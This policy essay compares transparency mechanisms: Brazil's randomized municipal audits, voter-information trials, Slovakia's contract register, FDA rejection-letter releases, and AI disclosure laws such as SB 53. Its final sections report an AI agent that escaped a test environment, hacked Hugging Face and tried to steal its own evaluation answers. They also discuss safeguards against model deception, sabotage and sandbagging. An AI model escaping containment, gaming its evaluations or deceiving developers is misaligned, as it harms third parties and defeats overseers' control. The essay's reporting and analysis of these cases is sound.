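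The first draw picked 26 municipalities, one in each state, and later draws picked 50 and then 60. Officials held the draws alongside the national lottery and invited journalists, political parties and civic groups to watch. All municipalities with fewer than 450,000 inhabitants, about 92 per cent of Brazil's 5,500, were eligible. A mayor whose town was drawn could not easily claim that the government had singled out an opponent.

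The Controladoria Geral da União (CGU), the federal government's internal audit office, then listed the federal money the town had received and sent 10 to 15 auditors for about ten days. They went through the accounts, inspected building works and public services, and heard complaints from residents. The CGU hired its auditors by competitive examination and paid them well, so they had less reason to take bribes. It sent each report to the federal audit court, the public prosecutors and the town's own legislature, posted a summary online and gave it to the media.

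*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) describes some of what the auditors found. São Francisco do Conde, in the state of Bahia, had paid a firm R$5 million for about nine kilometres of road that should have cost R$1 million. The firm had no construction experience and had paid another company R$1.8 million to do the work. It later emerged that the firm had given the mayor's family a flat worth R$600,000. In Capelinha, in Minas Gerais, the town had fake receipts for R$166,000 of medical goods, and the auditors found no record that the goods had entered the stores.

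### What voters did with the reports

Corrupt mayors may differ from honest ones in many ways that affect elections, such as having more money for campaigning, so comparing their results would not show how voters responded to the corruption. The lottery happened to select some towns for audit before the local elections of October 2004 and others afterwards. Ferraz and Finan compared mayors with equally bad reports in the two groups to estimate how having the report before the election affected the vote.

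Ferraz and Finan studied 373 towns whose mayors were in their first term and could stand again. The CGU released its findings before the election in 205 towns and after it in 168. The researchers counted how often each report mentioned rigged procurement, diverted funds or inflated invoices. At least 73 per cent of the towns had one or more such violations, and the average was 1.74 per town.

Across all mayors, early publication lowered the re-election rate by 3.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could easily have been zero. But this average combines mayors found to have committed violations with mayors who were cleared. In towns with early reports, about 53 per cent of mayors with no violations won re-election, against about 20 per cent of those with three. In towns with late reports, the rate was near 40 per cent almost regardless of how many violations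 the auditors later found.

In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, publishing the audits lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points if the audit found two violations and by about 14 if it found three, and raised it by about 7 if it found none. Voters apparently assumed that their mayor was somewhat corrupt and punished only those who turned out to be worse.

These figures leave out eleven towns with more than five violations. With those towns included, the estimated effect of each extra violation falls from 7 points to 3.8 and could easily be due to chance. Even without them, the 7-point estimate is significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. A model that lets the effect level off among the most corrupt mayors gives a clearer result, with a loss of almost 18 points at three violations. The pattern is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

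The effect of the audits seems to have depended heavily on local radio. Few people in small Brazilian towns read a newspaper, and many follow local politics through AM stations, whose hosts take calls about bad services and corruption. A report of three violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by about 4 percentage points in towns with no station and by about 16 in towns with one station. A clean report helped only in towns with a station, where it raised the mayor's chance by 17 points.

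Radio stations were not randomly assigned to towns, so other differences between towns with and without stations may explain part of the effect. Ferraz and Finan tested the most likely alternatives, including income, literacy, inequality and political competition, and the result held. They also found no similar effect for newspapers or television.

Rival candidates spread the findings too. In Viçosa, a small town in Alagoas, the challenger handed out pamphlets about the audit and showed the report on a large screen in the town centre. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the CGU.

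### Voters or prosecutors

Removing a corrupt mayor does not necessarily make the next one honest, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, studied whether an audit reduced corruption in later years. Because the lottery had selected some towns more than once, they could compare previously audited towns with towns being audited for the first time. The sample included 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, so nearly 300 were repeat audits.

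A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made subsequent legal action 20 per cent more likely. To explain why corruption fell, Avis and his colleagues fitted a model in which politicians weigh the gains from corruption against the risk of losing office and other consequences, such as prosecution. In the fitted model, most of the fall came from politicians' greater fear of those other consequences, and voters accounted for less of it.

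The 8 and 20 per cent figures come from the lottery, whereas the division between voters and other threats depends on the model's assumptions. If the model is right, confidential audits might have deterred mayors nearly as well, because the CGU also sent its reports to prosecutors. But prosecutors may find it harder to ignore a report that the town has heard about on the radio. Nobody randomly assigned towns to secret or published audits, so the Brazilian data cannot show how much publication added.

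An experiment in Indonesia also suggests that auditors with official powers curb corruption more than watchful citizens do. Ferraz and Finan cite Benjamin Olken's study of 608 villages, which found that central audits controlled corruption in building projects better than grassroots monitoring did.

### Six trials that changed few votes

Civic groups and foreign donors often give voters facts about their politicians directly, hoping to achieve what Brazilian radio stations did. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on coordinated experiments, called Metaketa I, that tested this approach. The research teams registered their predictions and methods before seeing any data and promised to publish whatever they found. They completed six trials, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico, but did not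 complete a seventh in India.

In the two months before an election, the researchers gave randomly chosen voters a leaflet, text message or video about the incumbent. In Benin the material described how active the local legislator had been, and in Brazil it drew on audits of the mayor's accounts. Most teams had asked people beforehand what they believed, so they knew whether the information was good or bad news to each person. After the election, the researchers asked people how they had voted.

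Good news raised support for incumbents by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.0 to 3.2), and bad news raised it by an estimated 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5). Fewer than one in a hundred of 18,886 variations of the analysis produced a significant effect on votes.

The messages failed even though voters did not already know the facts. Voters' earlier beliefs had almost no correlation with how their politicians had performed. But on average, the new information did not change what they thought of a politician's honesty or effort. In some trials, voters also had trouble understanding it.

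Trust in the federal auditors probably does not explain why Brazilian voters reacted more strongly in 2004. The Metaketa trials in Brazil and Mexico and one of those in Uganda also used findings from independent audits, and across the trials the effect of the information did not depend on how credible people thought its source was. Independent auditors may be necessary to establish the facts, but their findings were not enough to change votes in these trials.

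How the facts reached people is a better explanation. Someone who reads a leaflet at home does not know whether the neighbours have seen it, and may never hear it mentioned again. A radio host can talk about the same overpriced road every morning until the election, and a challenger can build a campaign on it. Three of the Metaketa teams presented their information publicly as well as privately. Good news then had a large effect but bad news did not, and most of the effect came from one trial, so the results support this explanation only weakly.

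The results are also closer than they look, because the studies measured different things. Dunning and colleagues measured individual votes, while Ferraz and Finan mainly reported whether mayors stayed in office, and a small swing in votes can decide a close race. Among mayors who ran again, Ferraz and Finan found that early audits reduced the change in vote share by about 3 points on average, give or take 3.5. That range overlaps with the one for bad news in the Metaketa trials. But this does not explain the much heavier losses of mayors with two or three violations.

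Self-reported votes may have hidden some effects in the trials. In Mexico, where the method for keeping survey answers secret confused many people, the researchers trusted the official results more. In those results, the leaflets raised the incumbent party's vote share, but by significantly less where the leaflets reported more malfeasance. Ferraz and Finan may also have overestimated the effect, since theirs is a single study whose main result depends on how it treats eleven towns. Six trials with methods fixed in advance are stronger evidence about leaflets and text messages, but they are less informative about a scandal that a whole town is discussing.

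### No publication, no contract

Slovakia tried to expose the misuse of public money by publishing contracts instead of sending auditors. Since 1 January 2011, its public bodies have had to publish most of their contracts online before the contracts can take effect. Transparency International Slovakia, an anti-corruption group, called the scheme radical transparency in the title of a 2015 study. The scheme is radical because it makes publication the default, but it covers contracts and spending, not the discussions behind them, so officials have no reason to fear that it will expose their candid advice.

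The duty applies to any written contract that involves public money, public property or European Union funds. The October 2011 text in Zbierka zákonov (2000), the official collection of Slovak laws, exempts employment contracts, among others, and lets authorities leave out clauses containing legally protected information. According to the Open Society Foundations, the duty has no minimum contract value, and almost half of the published contracts have only a nominal value because they are amendments, framework agreements or barter deals. Ministries and the bodies under them publish their contracts in a central register. Other authorities can use their own websites or an official bulletin, as vLex's *Publication Duty Endangering The Validity Of Contracts* explains.

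Under the Slovak Civil Code, if nobody publishes such a contract within three months, it is treated as never having been made. If a town hall forgets to post its contract with a builder for resurfacing a school playground, the builder cannot rely on the contract to demand payment. The builder therefore has a strong reason to check the register before starting work. In Sweden, usually only the person who wants a document has a reason to press for it, whereas the Slovak rule gives a supplier who wants to be paid a reason to press for publication. The rule can also penalize an honest supplier for a clerk's mistake, and lawyers soon asked what counted as proper publication.

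### Who used the register, and what changed

Slovakia's central contract register cost only €20,000 to create, according to *Learning from Slovakia's Experience of Contract Publication* (2015), in which the Center for Global Development, an American research group, summarizes the Transparency International study. Some officials said that posting everything took less time than answering individual requests. In the scheme's first four years, from 2011 to 2014, central government bodies put over 780,000 contracts online, while municipalities posted more than a million of their own.

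In November 2011, when the central register held over 85,000 contracts, The Slovak Spectator (2011) reported that watchdog groups found them difficult to search and were starting their own projects to make them more accessible. By 2015 more than one in ten Slovak adults, about 480,000 people, said they had looked up at least one contract or receipt. Even if some exaggerated, this is a far larger audience than Tang expected for her transcripts. People have an obvious reason to look up what their town paid for a playground, and they can understand the answer without much training.

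Journalists used the register too. Mentions of procurement in the mainstream media rose 26 per cent, from 1,398 in 2007–2010 to 1,765 in 2011–2014. Published contracts helped reveal that a shell company linked to a senior politician had sold CT scanners at double the normal price. Public bodies cancelled contracts for expensive seafood, cognac and luxury cars after the media noticed them. The Open Government Partnership cites an investigation by the newspaper *Denník N* that found hospitals paying up to twice the proper price for contrast agents used in medical scans.

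Competition for public contracts also appeared to improve. The share of government tenders that attracted a single bid fell from more than half in 2010 to a third by 2014. The average number of bidders rose from 1.6 to 3.7. Restricted tenders and direct purchases, which limit who can compete, fell from 21 per cent of the total to less than 4 per cent.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the register, because alongside it Slovakia introduced electronic procurement and reverse auctions (in which suppliers compete by lowering their prices), either of which could have attracted more bidders. Open Contracting Partnership's *Case Study*, based partly on interviews with journalists, researchers and officials, makes a more direct case for the effect on oversight, because the new data led watchdog groups to expand their work.

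Competition did not improve everywhere, either. The Slovak Spectator's *Competition rare in hospital tenders* reports on a study of almost 2,000 hospital tenders between March 2012 and February 2014, in which 63 per cent had only one bidder. Many suppliers therefore still faced no competition, but hospitals may have done even worse before 2011, so this does not prove that publication failed. The evidence on prices consists of individual scandals. These show that some officials were overpaying and that outsiders could catch them, but not that the state paid less on average.

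### Missing appendices and new exceptions

The penalty for not publishing a contract is severe, but it does less to ensure that published contracts are complete. Transparency International Slovakia checked almost 1,100 contracts from municipalities and state-owned companies and found that nearly a fifth were incomplete, often because the appendices were missing. A reader may need the appendix to learn what the authority was buying or at what price. A third of the contracts were in formats that computers could not read, which slows price comparisons across many contracts. Some contracts later disappeared or changed without notice.

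A public body can also avoid the rule lawfully if parliament grants an exemption. By 2015 the exemptions had grown to cover many contracts of state-owned companies, as well as land expropriation and the minting of coins. An exempt contract takes effect without publication, so the builder's interest in being paid gives it no reason to insist on publication.

The information act that contains the rule was still in force at the start of 2026, but politicians had tried to weaken another part of it. In December 2024 parliament passed a bill that introduced fees for access to public information, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Slovakia limits access to public information* (2024). President Peter Pellegrini vetoed the change and parliament overrode him. The Constitutional Court then struck down the fees, according to Radio Slovakia International's *Ombudsperson Hails Ruling Protecting Right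 to Information*. The dispute concerned information requests, not the contracts that authorities must publish unasked, but fees would have made it more expensive to request a contract's missing appendix.

### What auditors find and registers miss

Slovak authorities must publish paid invoices as well as contracts. Under such a rule, a rival builder in São Francisco do Conde could have seen that the town was paying R$5 million for nine kilometres of road, and might have raised the alarm. But the fake receipts in Capelinha would have looked normal online, because a register shows only what officials have put in writing. Someone had to go to the town and check whether the medicines had arrived.

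Brazil's method reached far fewer places than the Slovak register. Each draw picked 60 towns, which gave a town little more than a 1 per cent chance of being chosen, and the auditors mostly examined money that the town had already spent. The Slovak register covers contracts nationwide and publishes them before they take effect, early enough for someone to object. It needs no inspectors, but it depends on journalists, competitors and watchdog groups to read the contracts.

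The methods could also support each other. Auditors could use a register to pick out suspicious purchases before visiting a town, and a lottery would give officials some reason to fear a visit even if their paperwork looked sound.

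## The US drug regulator's rejection letters

Brazil's auditors published their findings about public officials, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long kept some of its most important findings about private companies confidential. When the FDA finishes reviewing a new medicine and decides that it cannot approve the application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter gives the reasons, which the FDA says mostly concern safety, effectiveness or manufacturing, and may recommend a remedy. People often call it a rejection letter, but the company can fix the problems and try again.

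The FDA's rules kept the letter confidential while the drug remained unapproved, and the company chose what to tell patients and investors. The agency would not even confirm that an application existed unless the company had disclosed it. Once the FDA approved a drug, it often posted the earlier letters with its other review documents. But if a drug never reached the market, the public could not learn why the agency had turned it down.

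Publishing these letters is a form of rationale transparency, but it exposes the company's conduct more than the agency's.

### What companies left out

In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA published a study in *The BMJ* that compared 61 of the letters, sent between August 2008 and June 2013, with what the companies had told the public. *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015) reports that 48 of the letters concerned drugs and 13 concerned biologics, which are medicines made from living organisms. The letters were secret, so only people with access to the agency's files could have done the study.

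Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters (18 per cent). The letters contained 687 statements of what was wrong, and press releases matched 93 of them (14 per cent). RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that companies disclosed 30 of the 191 statements about efficacy and 22 of the 150 about safety. They left out about 85 per cent of the agency's concerns on those two subjects, a figure the FDA still quotes.

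That figure somewhat overstates how much the press releases left out, because it includes concerns from letters that companies never announced. It also counts minor and serious concerns equally. The results for the most serious concerns are more informative. Companies disclosed the need for a new clinical trial in press releases for 19 of the 32 letters that called for one. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this. Seven is a small number, but anyone considering joining another trial of one of those drugs would have wanted to know. Doshi (2015) pointed out in *The many problems of the research enterprise* that no company published the letter itself.

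A later study by FDA researchers found that companies disclosed even less at an earlier stage. The agency sends a refuse-to-file letter when it considers an application too deficient to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies had announced only 16 of 103 such letters and disclosed 35 of the 644 reasons in them. Scientific deficiencies made up 544 of the reasons, so most of the undisclosed ones were scientific rather than missing paperwork.

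### Releases and pauses

The FDA had considered publishing complete response letters before. In 2010 its transparency task force proposed releasing each letter when the agency issued it. Companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information, and the FDA did not act. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, supported publication at his confirmation hearing but then decided against it. *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by Josh Morrison, head of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, quotes him as saying that the obstacle was "never industry objections" but the number of staff needed to redact the letters.

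On 10 July 2025, under Commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters in the name of "radical transparency". The letters concerned applications submitted between 2020 and 2024 for drugs the agency had since approved. Staff had removed trade secrets and confidential commercial information. *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) noted that most of the letters were already on the agency's website. Collecting them in one database made it easier to look for common mistakes but revealed little new information.

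The more important change came on 4 September 2025, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly. It would keep company names but remove personal information and commercial secrets. According to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025), the public had never before had access to letters about drugs that remained unapproved. The FDA cited an executive order directing agencies to release scientific information that would clearly affect important public policies or private decisions.

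The FDA published the letters without consulting the public or changing its regulations, although Lurie had told reporters in 2015 that publication would probably require a change, according to The Rheumatologist. On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the agency on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The main request, which Dickos and Butler (2026) describe as modest in *CRL Release Update*, was for the FDA to give applicants notice and a chance to object before it published a letter, as it already does when someone requests possibly confidential records under the Freedom of Information Act. But the petition also argued that the releases were unlawful and should stop.

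As of 29 April, Dickos and Butler knew of no lawsuit against the policy. They said a company would find it tricky to keep an application secret by suing over it in public.

The FDA stopped releasing new letters that month. The health department confirmed only in July that the agency had "temporarily paused" the practice, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Days later, on 10 July, the FDA posted another batch. Fierce Biotech counted 14 letters in it, while BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) reported 16.

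Makary had left by then. In April he had asked Congress to state explicitly that the FDA may release information from the letters. The agency was also working on a rule that would give the commissioner more discretion to publish them and end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. RAPS reported that the FDA planned to issue the proposed rule in October 2026.

On 2 October, the FDA renewed its commitment to openness in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), which put rejection letters first in a list of priorities. About six weeks later, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the releases seemed to have stopped again.

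### What companies say now

Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* said in 2026 that companies had become more forthcoming about rejections. They have good reason to be, since investors can now compare a company's statement with the FDA's letter and use any discrepancy in a lawsuit, as the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton warned in April 2026 in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)*. A shareholder who finds that a company misdescribed a letter can sell the shares or sue, while few readers of Audrey Tang's transcripts could do much about what they found.

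This looks like a discipline effect on companies, but the evidence is only the analysts' impressions. A better test would repeat the 2015 comparison with letters and press releases from before and after September 2025. Researchers outside the FDA could now do this, as long as the agency keeps publishing the letters. They would have to allow for any changes in the kinds of drugs and companies involved.

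The case of Corcept Therapeutics shows the value and limits of the letters. In late 2025, the FDA declined to approve the company's drug relacorilant, a treatment for excess levels of the hormone cortisol. BioSpace's *Complete response letters* reports that the chief executive, Joseph Belanoff, expressed surprise. STAT News later reported, citing the letter, that the agency had concerns about the drug's clinical development programme, according to RAPS. Readers could then compare the company's reaction with the regulator's reasons. But the minutes of meetings between companies and the FDA remain private, so outsiders often cannot tell how much warning a company had.

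Benefits to patients are harder to measure. They are clearest for drugs already on sale, because American doctors can prescribe an approved drug for a use that the FDA has not approved. If the agency has turned down that use because of a safety problem, the letter could affect prescriptions written the same week. Barbara Mintzes, who wrote an editorial accompanying the 2015 study, thought the letters would be particularly useful in such cases. If a drug is not yet on sale, the letter mainly helps people deciding whether to join a trial.

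### Trade secrets and free riders

Covington & Burling examined 127 published letters about unapproved applications. At least 36 revealed an application that nobody had publicly disclosed. In almost half of the 127, the FDA had not redacted the substance of the deficiencies, and in four it had left in clinical details that the firm called highly sensitive in its petition. The firm was making a client's case, and it did not specifically accuse the FDA of releasing a trade secret. But revealing the 36 applications is a serious legal problem for the agency, because its own regulations required it to keep their existence confidential.

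The FDA says that published letters help companies avoid one another's mistakes. The petitioner also objected on economic grounds, replying that this amounts to admitting that competitors will profit from work they did not pay for.

Suppose a company spends four years on a trial that measures whether a drug shrinks tumours, and the FDA replies that it needs evidence of longer survival. A competitor with a similar drug reads the letter and designs its own trial to measure survival from the start. The competitor's patients avoid a trial that could not have led to approval, and an effective drug may reach the market years sooner. The first company loses part of its lead, although it paid for the trial that its competitor learned from.

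Redaction can protect a manufacturing recipe, but it can't remove the advice that helps a competitor without also removing what makes the letter useful to the public. The main question is how much less willing companies would be to develop drugs if they couldn't keep their failures secret. Patents still protect the drug itself, which suggests that the loss would often be tolerable. It could be more serious for a small company whose main advantage is being first.

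### Share prices

A rejection can make a small company's share price collapse, and publishing the letter may cause a second fall if the reasons are worse than the company had suggested. That second fall is mostly a reason to publish, because people who bought shares between the two falls had paid too much. Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Pauses Release of New CRL’s Following Citizen’s Petition* (2026) reports that investors and analysts broadly welcomed the disclosures, and that smaller companies with less regulatory experience may have the most to learn from them.

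The petition contains a better version of the objection. A complete response letter focuses on an application's problems, so it may discourage support for a drug even when the company could fix them. The company can publish its own response, including data that the FDA would have to redact, but worried investors may not wait for it.

European practice suggests that regulators can publish refusals routinely. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills News, the European Medicines Agency explains a refusal on the Friday after the meeting that decided it, and publishes the full documents two weeks after the European Commission's final decision. With a fixed timetable, investors also know when to expect the information. The FDA's pause left them unsure when to expect it. The agency turned down Grace Therapeutics' injectable drug for bleeding around the brain on 23 April 2026 and did not post the letter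 until 10 July.

### Would reviewers write less candidly?

Publication might also change the letters. A reviewer who expects journalists and rival companies to read a letter might leave out a tentative suggestion or make a criticism vaguer, a conformity effect like the one Greenspan predicted at the Federal Reserve. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June 2026 that the releases broke the FDA's regulations and could hinder its discussions with companies, as RAPS's *Expert* reports.

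There is reason to expect a smaller effect here. Members of the Fed's committee could stay silent without anyone noticing, but a company that receives a vague letter cannot tell what to fix and will ask. It may also submit another inadequate application, which the same reviewers would have to read. However, reviewers could write the minimum in the letter and give their frank advice in a private meeting. The company would then get the help it needs, but the public record would become less informative.

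The FDA has released letters that its staff wrote before September 2025, at a time when they could expect letters about unapproved drugs to stay private. Researchers could compare these with later letters to see whether reviewers have become less specific, much as economists compared the Fed's discussions before and after 1993. But any change might have causes other than publication. The FDA's main drug centre lost more than 1,000 staff in the 2025 fiscal year, leaving it with just under 5,000, and overstretched reviewers may write shorter letters whether or not the letters will be published.

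### Openness at the agency's discretion

In April 2025, three months before the first release, the health department dismissed many of the people who answered freedom of information requests at its agencies. The cuts included the entire records office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The department was therefore weakening the public's ability to request specific documents while it prepared to publish documents that it had selected itself.

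Someone who requests a record under the Freedom of Information Act can sue if the agency refuses or takes too long. When the FDA stopped posting letters in April 2026, nobody had a comparable way to make it keep its promise. A patient could have requested a particular letter, but the FDA had long held that the act's exemptions covered letters about unapproved drugs. Even a clear legal right to records is less useful when an agency has too few staff to find and redact them.

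Voluntary publication also needs those staff, as Gottlieb warned. In the column, Morrison considers whether AI could help with redaction, which might make releases faster and more consistent. Giving companies notice, as requested in the petition, would probably catch some mistakes but add to the staff's work.

By the end of September 2027, Congress is due to renew the law under which drug companies help fund the FDA's reviews. It could settle the matter then by requiring the agency to publish every letter by a fixed deadline. Makary asked only for permission to publish, and the planned rule would give the commissioner more discretion. Either change would help the FDA defend itself against companies that want their letters kept secret, but a future commissioner could still stop publishing the letters.

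## What AI developers must publish and what they have published

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, long decided for themselves what to tell the public about the dangers of their products. By 2025 the leading ones were publishing two kinds of document. A safety framework sets out how a company will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. No American law specifically required either document or obliged a company to follow its own framework.

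Three laws turn some of AI developers' voluntary disclosures into legal duties. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws require little disclosure about the discussions in which a company decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

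### Where the duties came from

In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in *Time*. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that spring because he doubted it would act responsibly. Ball, a policy researcher, had opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had just vetoed. They agreed on four measures. Companies should tell the public when a model in development first shows a major new capability. They should publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. They should also publish their arguments that a model is safe, so that outside experts can criticise them. Employees who report dangers should have legal protection.

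In July 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a framework for legislation. It would have applied only to the largest developers, requiring them to publish a safety framework and system cards but letting them redact trade secrets and details that might endanger the public. It would also have made it illegal for a company to lie about complying with its own safety framework. That provision would give a voluntary document legal force without requiring regulators to write technical standards for a technology that changes every few months.

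Two days later state senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, added similar duties to SB 53. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credits the recommendations of a working group that Newsom had convened. The group summed up its approach as "trust, but verify".

The law is close to Anthropic's design but includes only part of what Kokotajlo and Ball wanted. Companies must publish summaries of their risk assessments, but not a full argument that their models are safe. They do not have to publish the principles they train a model to follow, or tell the public about a dangerous capability in a model they have not released. Requiring that last disclosure was perhaps the most ambitious of the four measures.

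### The rules compared

The table draws on California's *SB 53* (2025), New York's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026, and the EU's AI Act and code of practice. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
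|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models; stricter duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
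| Public | Safety framework; a report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments | Same, plus a list of large developers that have registered | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed to manage risk |
| Officials only | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Technical documentation; full frameworks and model reports; incident reports |
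| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or as other laws require | Same | Under the code, commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
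| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which she signed into law the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amended act copies much of SB 53 word for word. But it requires a company's framework to describe its practices "in detail", and it lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules requiring further publication. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*.

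SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which is a form of rationale transparency. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so a company can comply by making weak commitments and meeting them.

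A company must publish its report on each model before or when it makes the model available to others. A model that the company uses only internally needs no public report, even if it is more capable than any model on sale. Instead, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

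These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, as are reports of safety incidents. The legislature said that releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report of incidents with the details anonymised and combined. Because so few companies are covered, the office may have to leave out a great deal to keep them anonymous.

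Tiered disclosure of this kind gives officials information that companies would resist publishing, but outsiders cannot judge how well the officials use it. Redactions are similarly hard to check. A company must describe what it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 does not require it to show that text to anyone. The attorney general could presumably demand it during an investigation, but there is no routine check like the appeal a Swede can make when their municipality withholds a document.

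### An index, and some missing cards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measure of what developers disclose. For the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. Some companies submitted their own answers. For the rest, the researchers used an AI agent to help gather public information.

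The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, while Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's company xAI shared last place with 14. The previous average, in 2024, was 58, but the researchers had made the questions more demanding and changed the list of companies, so the fall alone doesn't show that companies had become more secretive. Meta's drop from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18 are harder to attribute to those changes.

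The index gives companies a point for disclosing information, whether or not it is favourable or has been checked by outsiders. It also covers topics, such as data and labour, that have little to do with catastrophic risk. IBM's lead shows that a large company can disclose far more than the frontier developers do, but IBM had less to lose because it was not competing to build the most capable model. The scores date from before SB 53 took effect, so they are most useful as a baseline.

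System cards were sometimes late or missing in 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. Under SB 53, a large developer that released a covered model without a card could face a penalty. But the law's definition of deployment excludes giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation, and a company might try to argue that a public preview falls under this exception.

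### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's safety framework. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the framework with what OpenAI had published about the model and concluded that the company had released it without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI broke SB 53 within about six weeks of the law taking effect.

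*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's defence that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's tests indicated that the model lacked such autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But the company said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

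Up to this point, SB 53 had worked as legislators presumably hoped. A small outside group was able to compare two public documents and found an apparent contradiction within days, and the company had to answer. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and a spokesperson for that office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors often have good reason for such silence, but it means the public cannot tell whether the office rejected the complaint or never examined it.

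The dispute may also lead companies to write vaguer frameworks. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own promises but permits false statements made reasonably and in good faith, so ambiguous wording is a useful defence. Fear of shareholder lawsuits seems to have made drug companies more forthcoming about FDA letters, but the FDA wrote those letters, whereas an AI developer writes both its promises and the account of how it kept them. New York's requirement for detail might limit the vagueness if the state's new office enforces it.

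### A hack that California did not count

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a letter to OpenAI on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) described an intrusion lasting several days in which an agent took more than 17,000 actions, trying to steal the answers to its own safety evaluation. According to a Reuters report cited in the letter, OpenAI did not notice for about a week.

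California's law did not require OpenAI to report the hack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the threshold. Under the statute's definitions, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if it is on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

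A fourth category has no minimum level of harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks out of a test and hacks another company arguably shows such a risk, but the developer would also have to establish that the model had deceived it, and not merely exploited a weakness in its containment.

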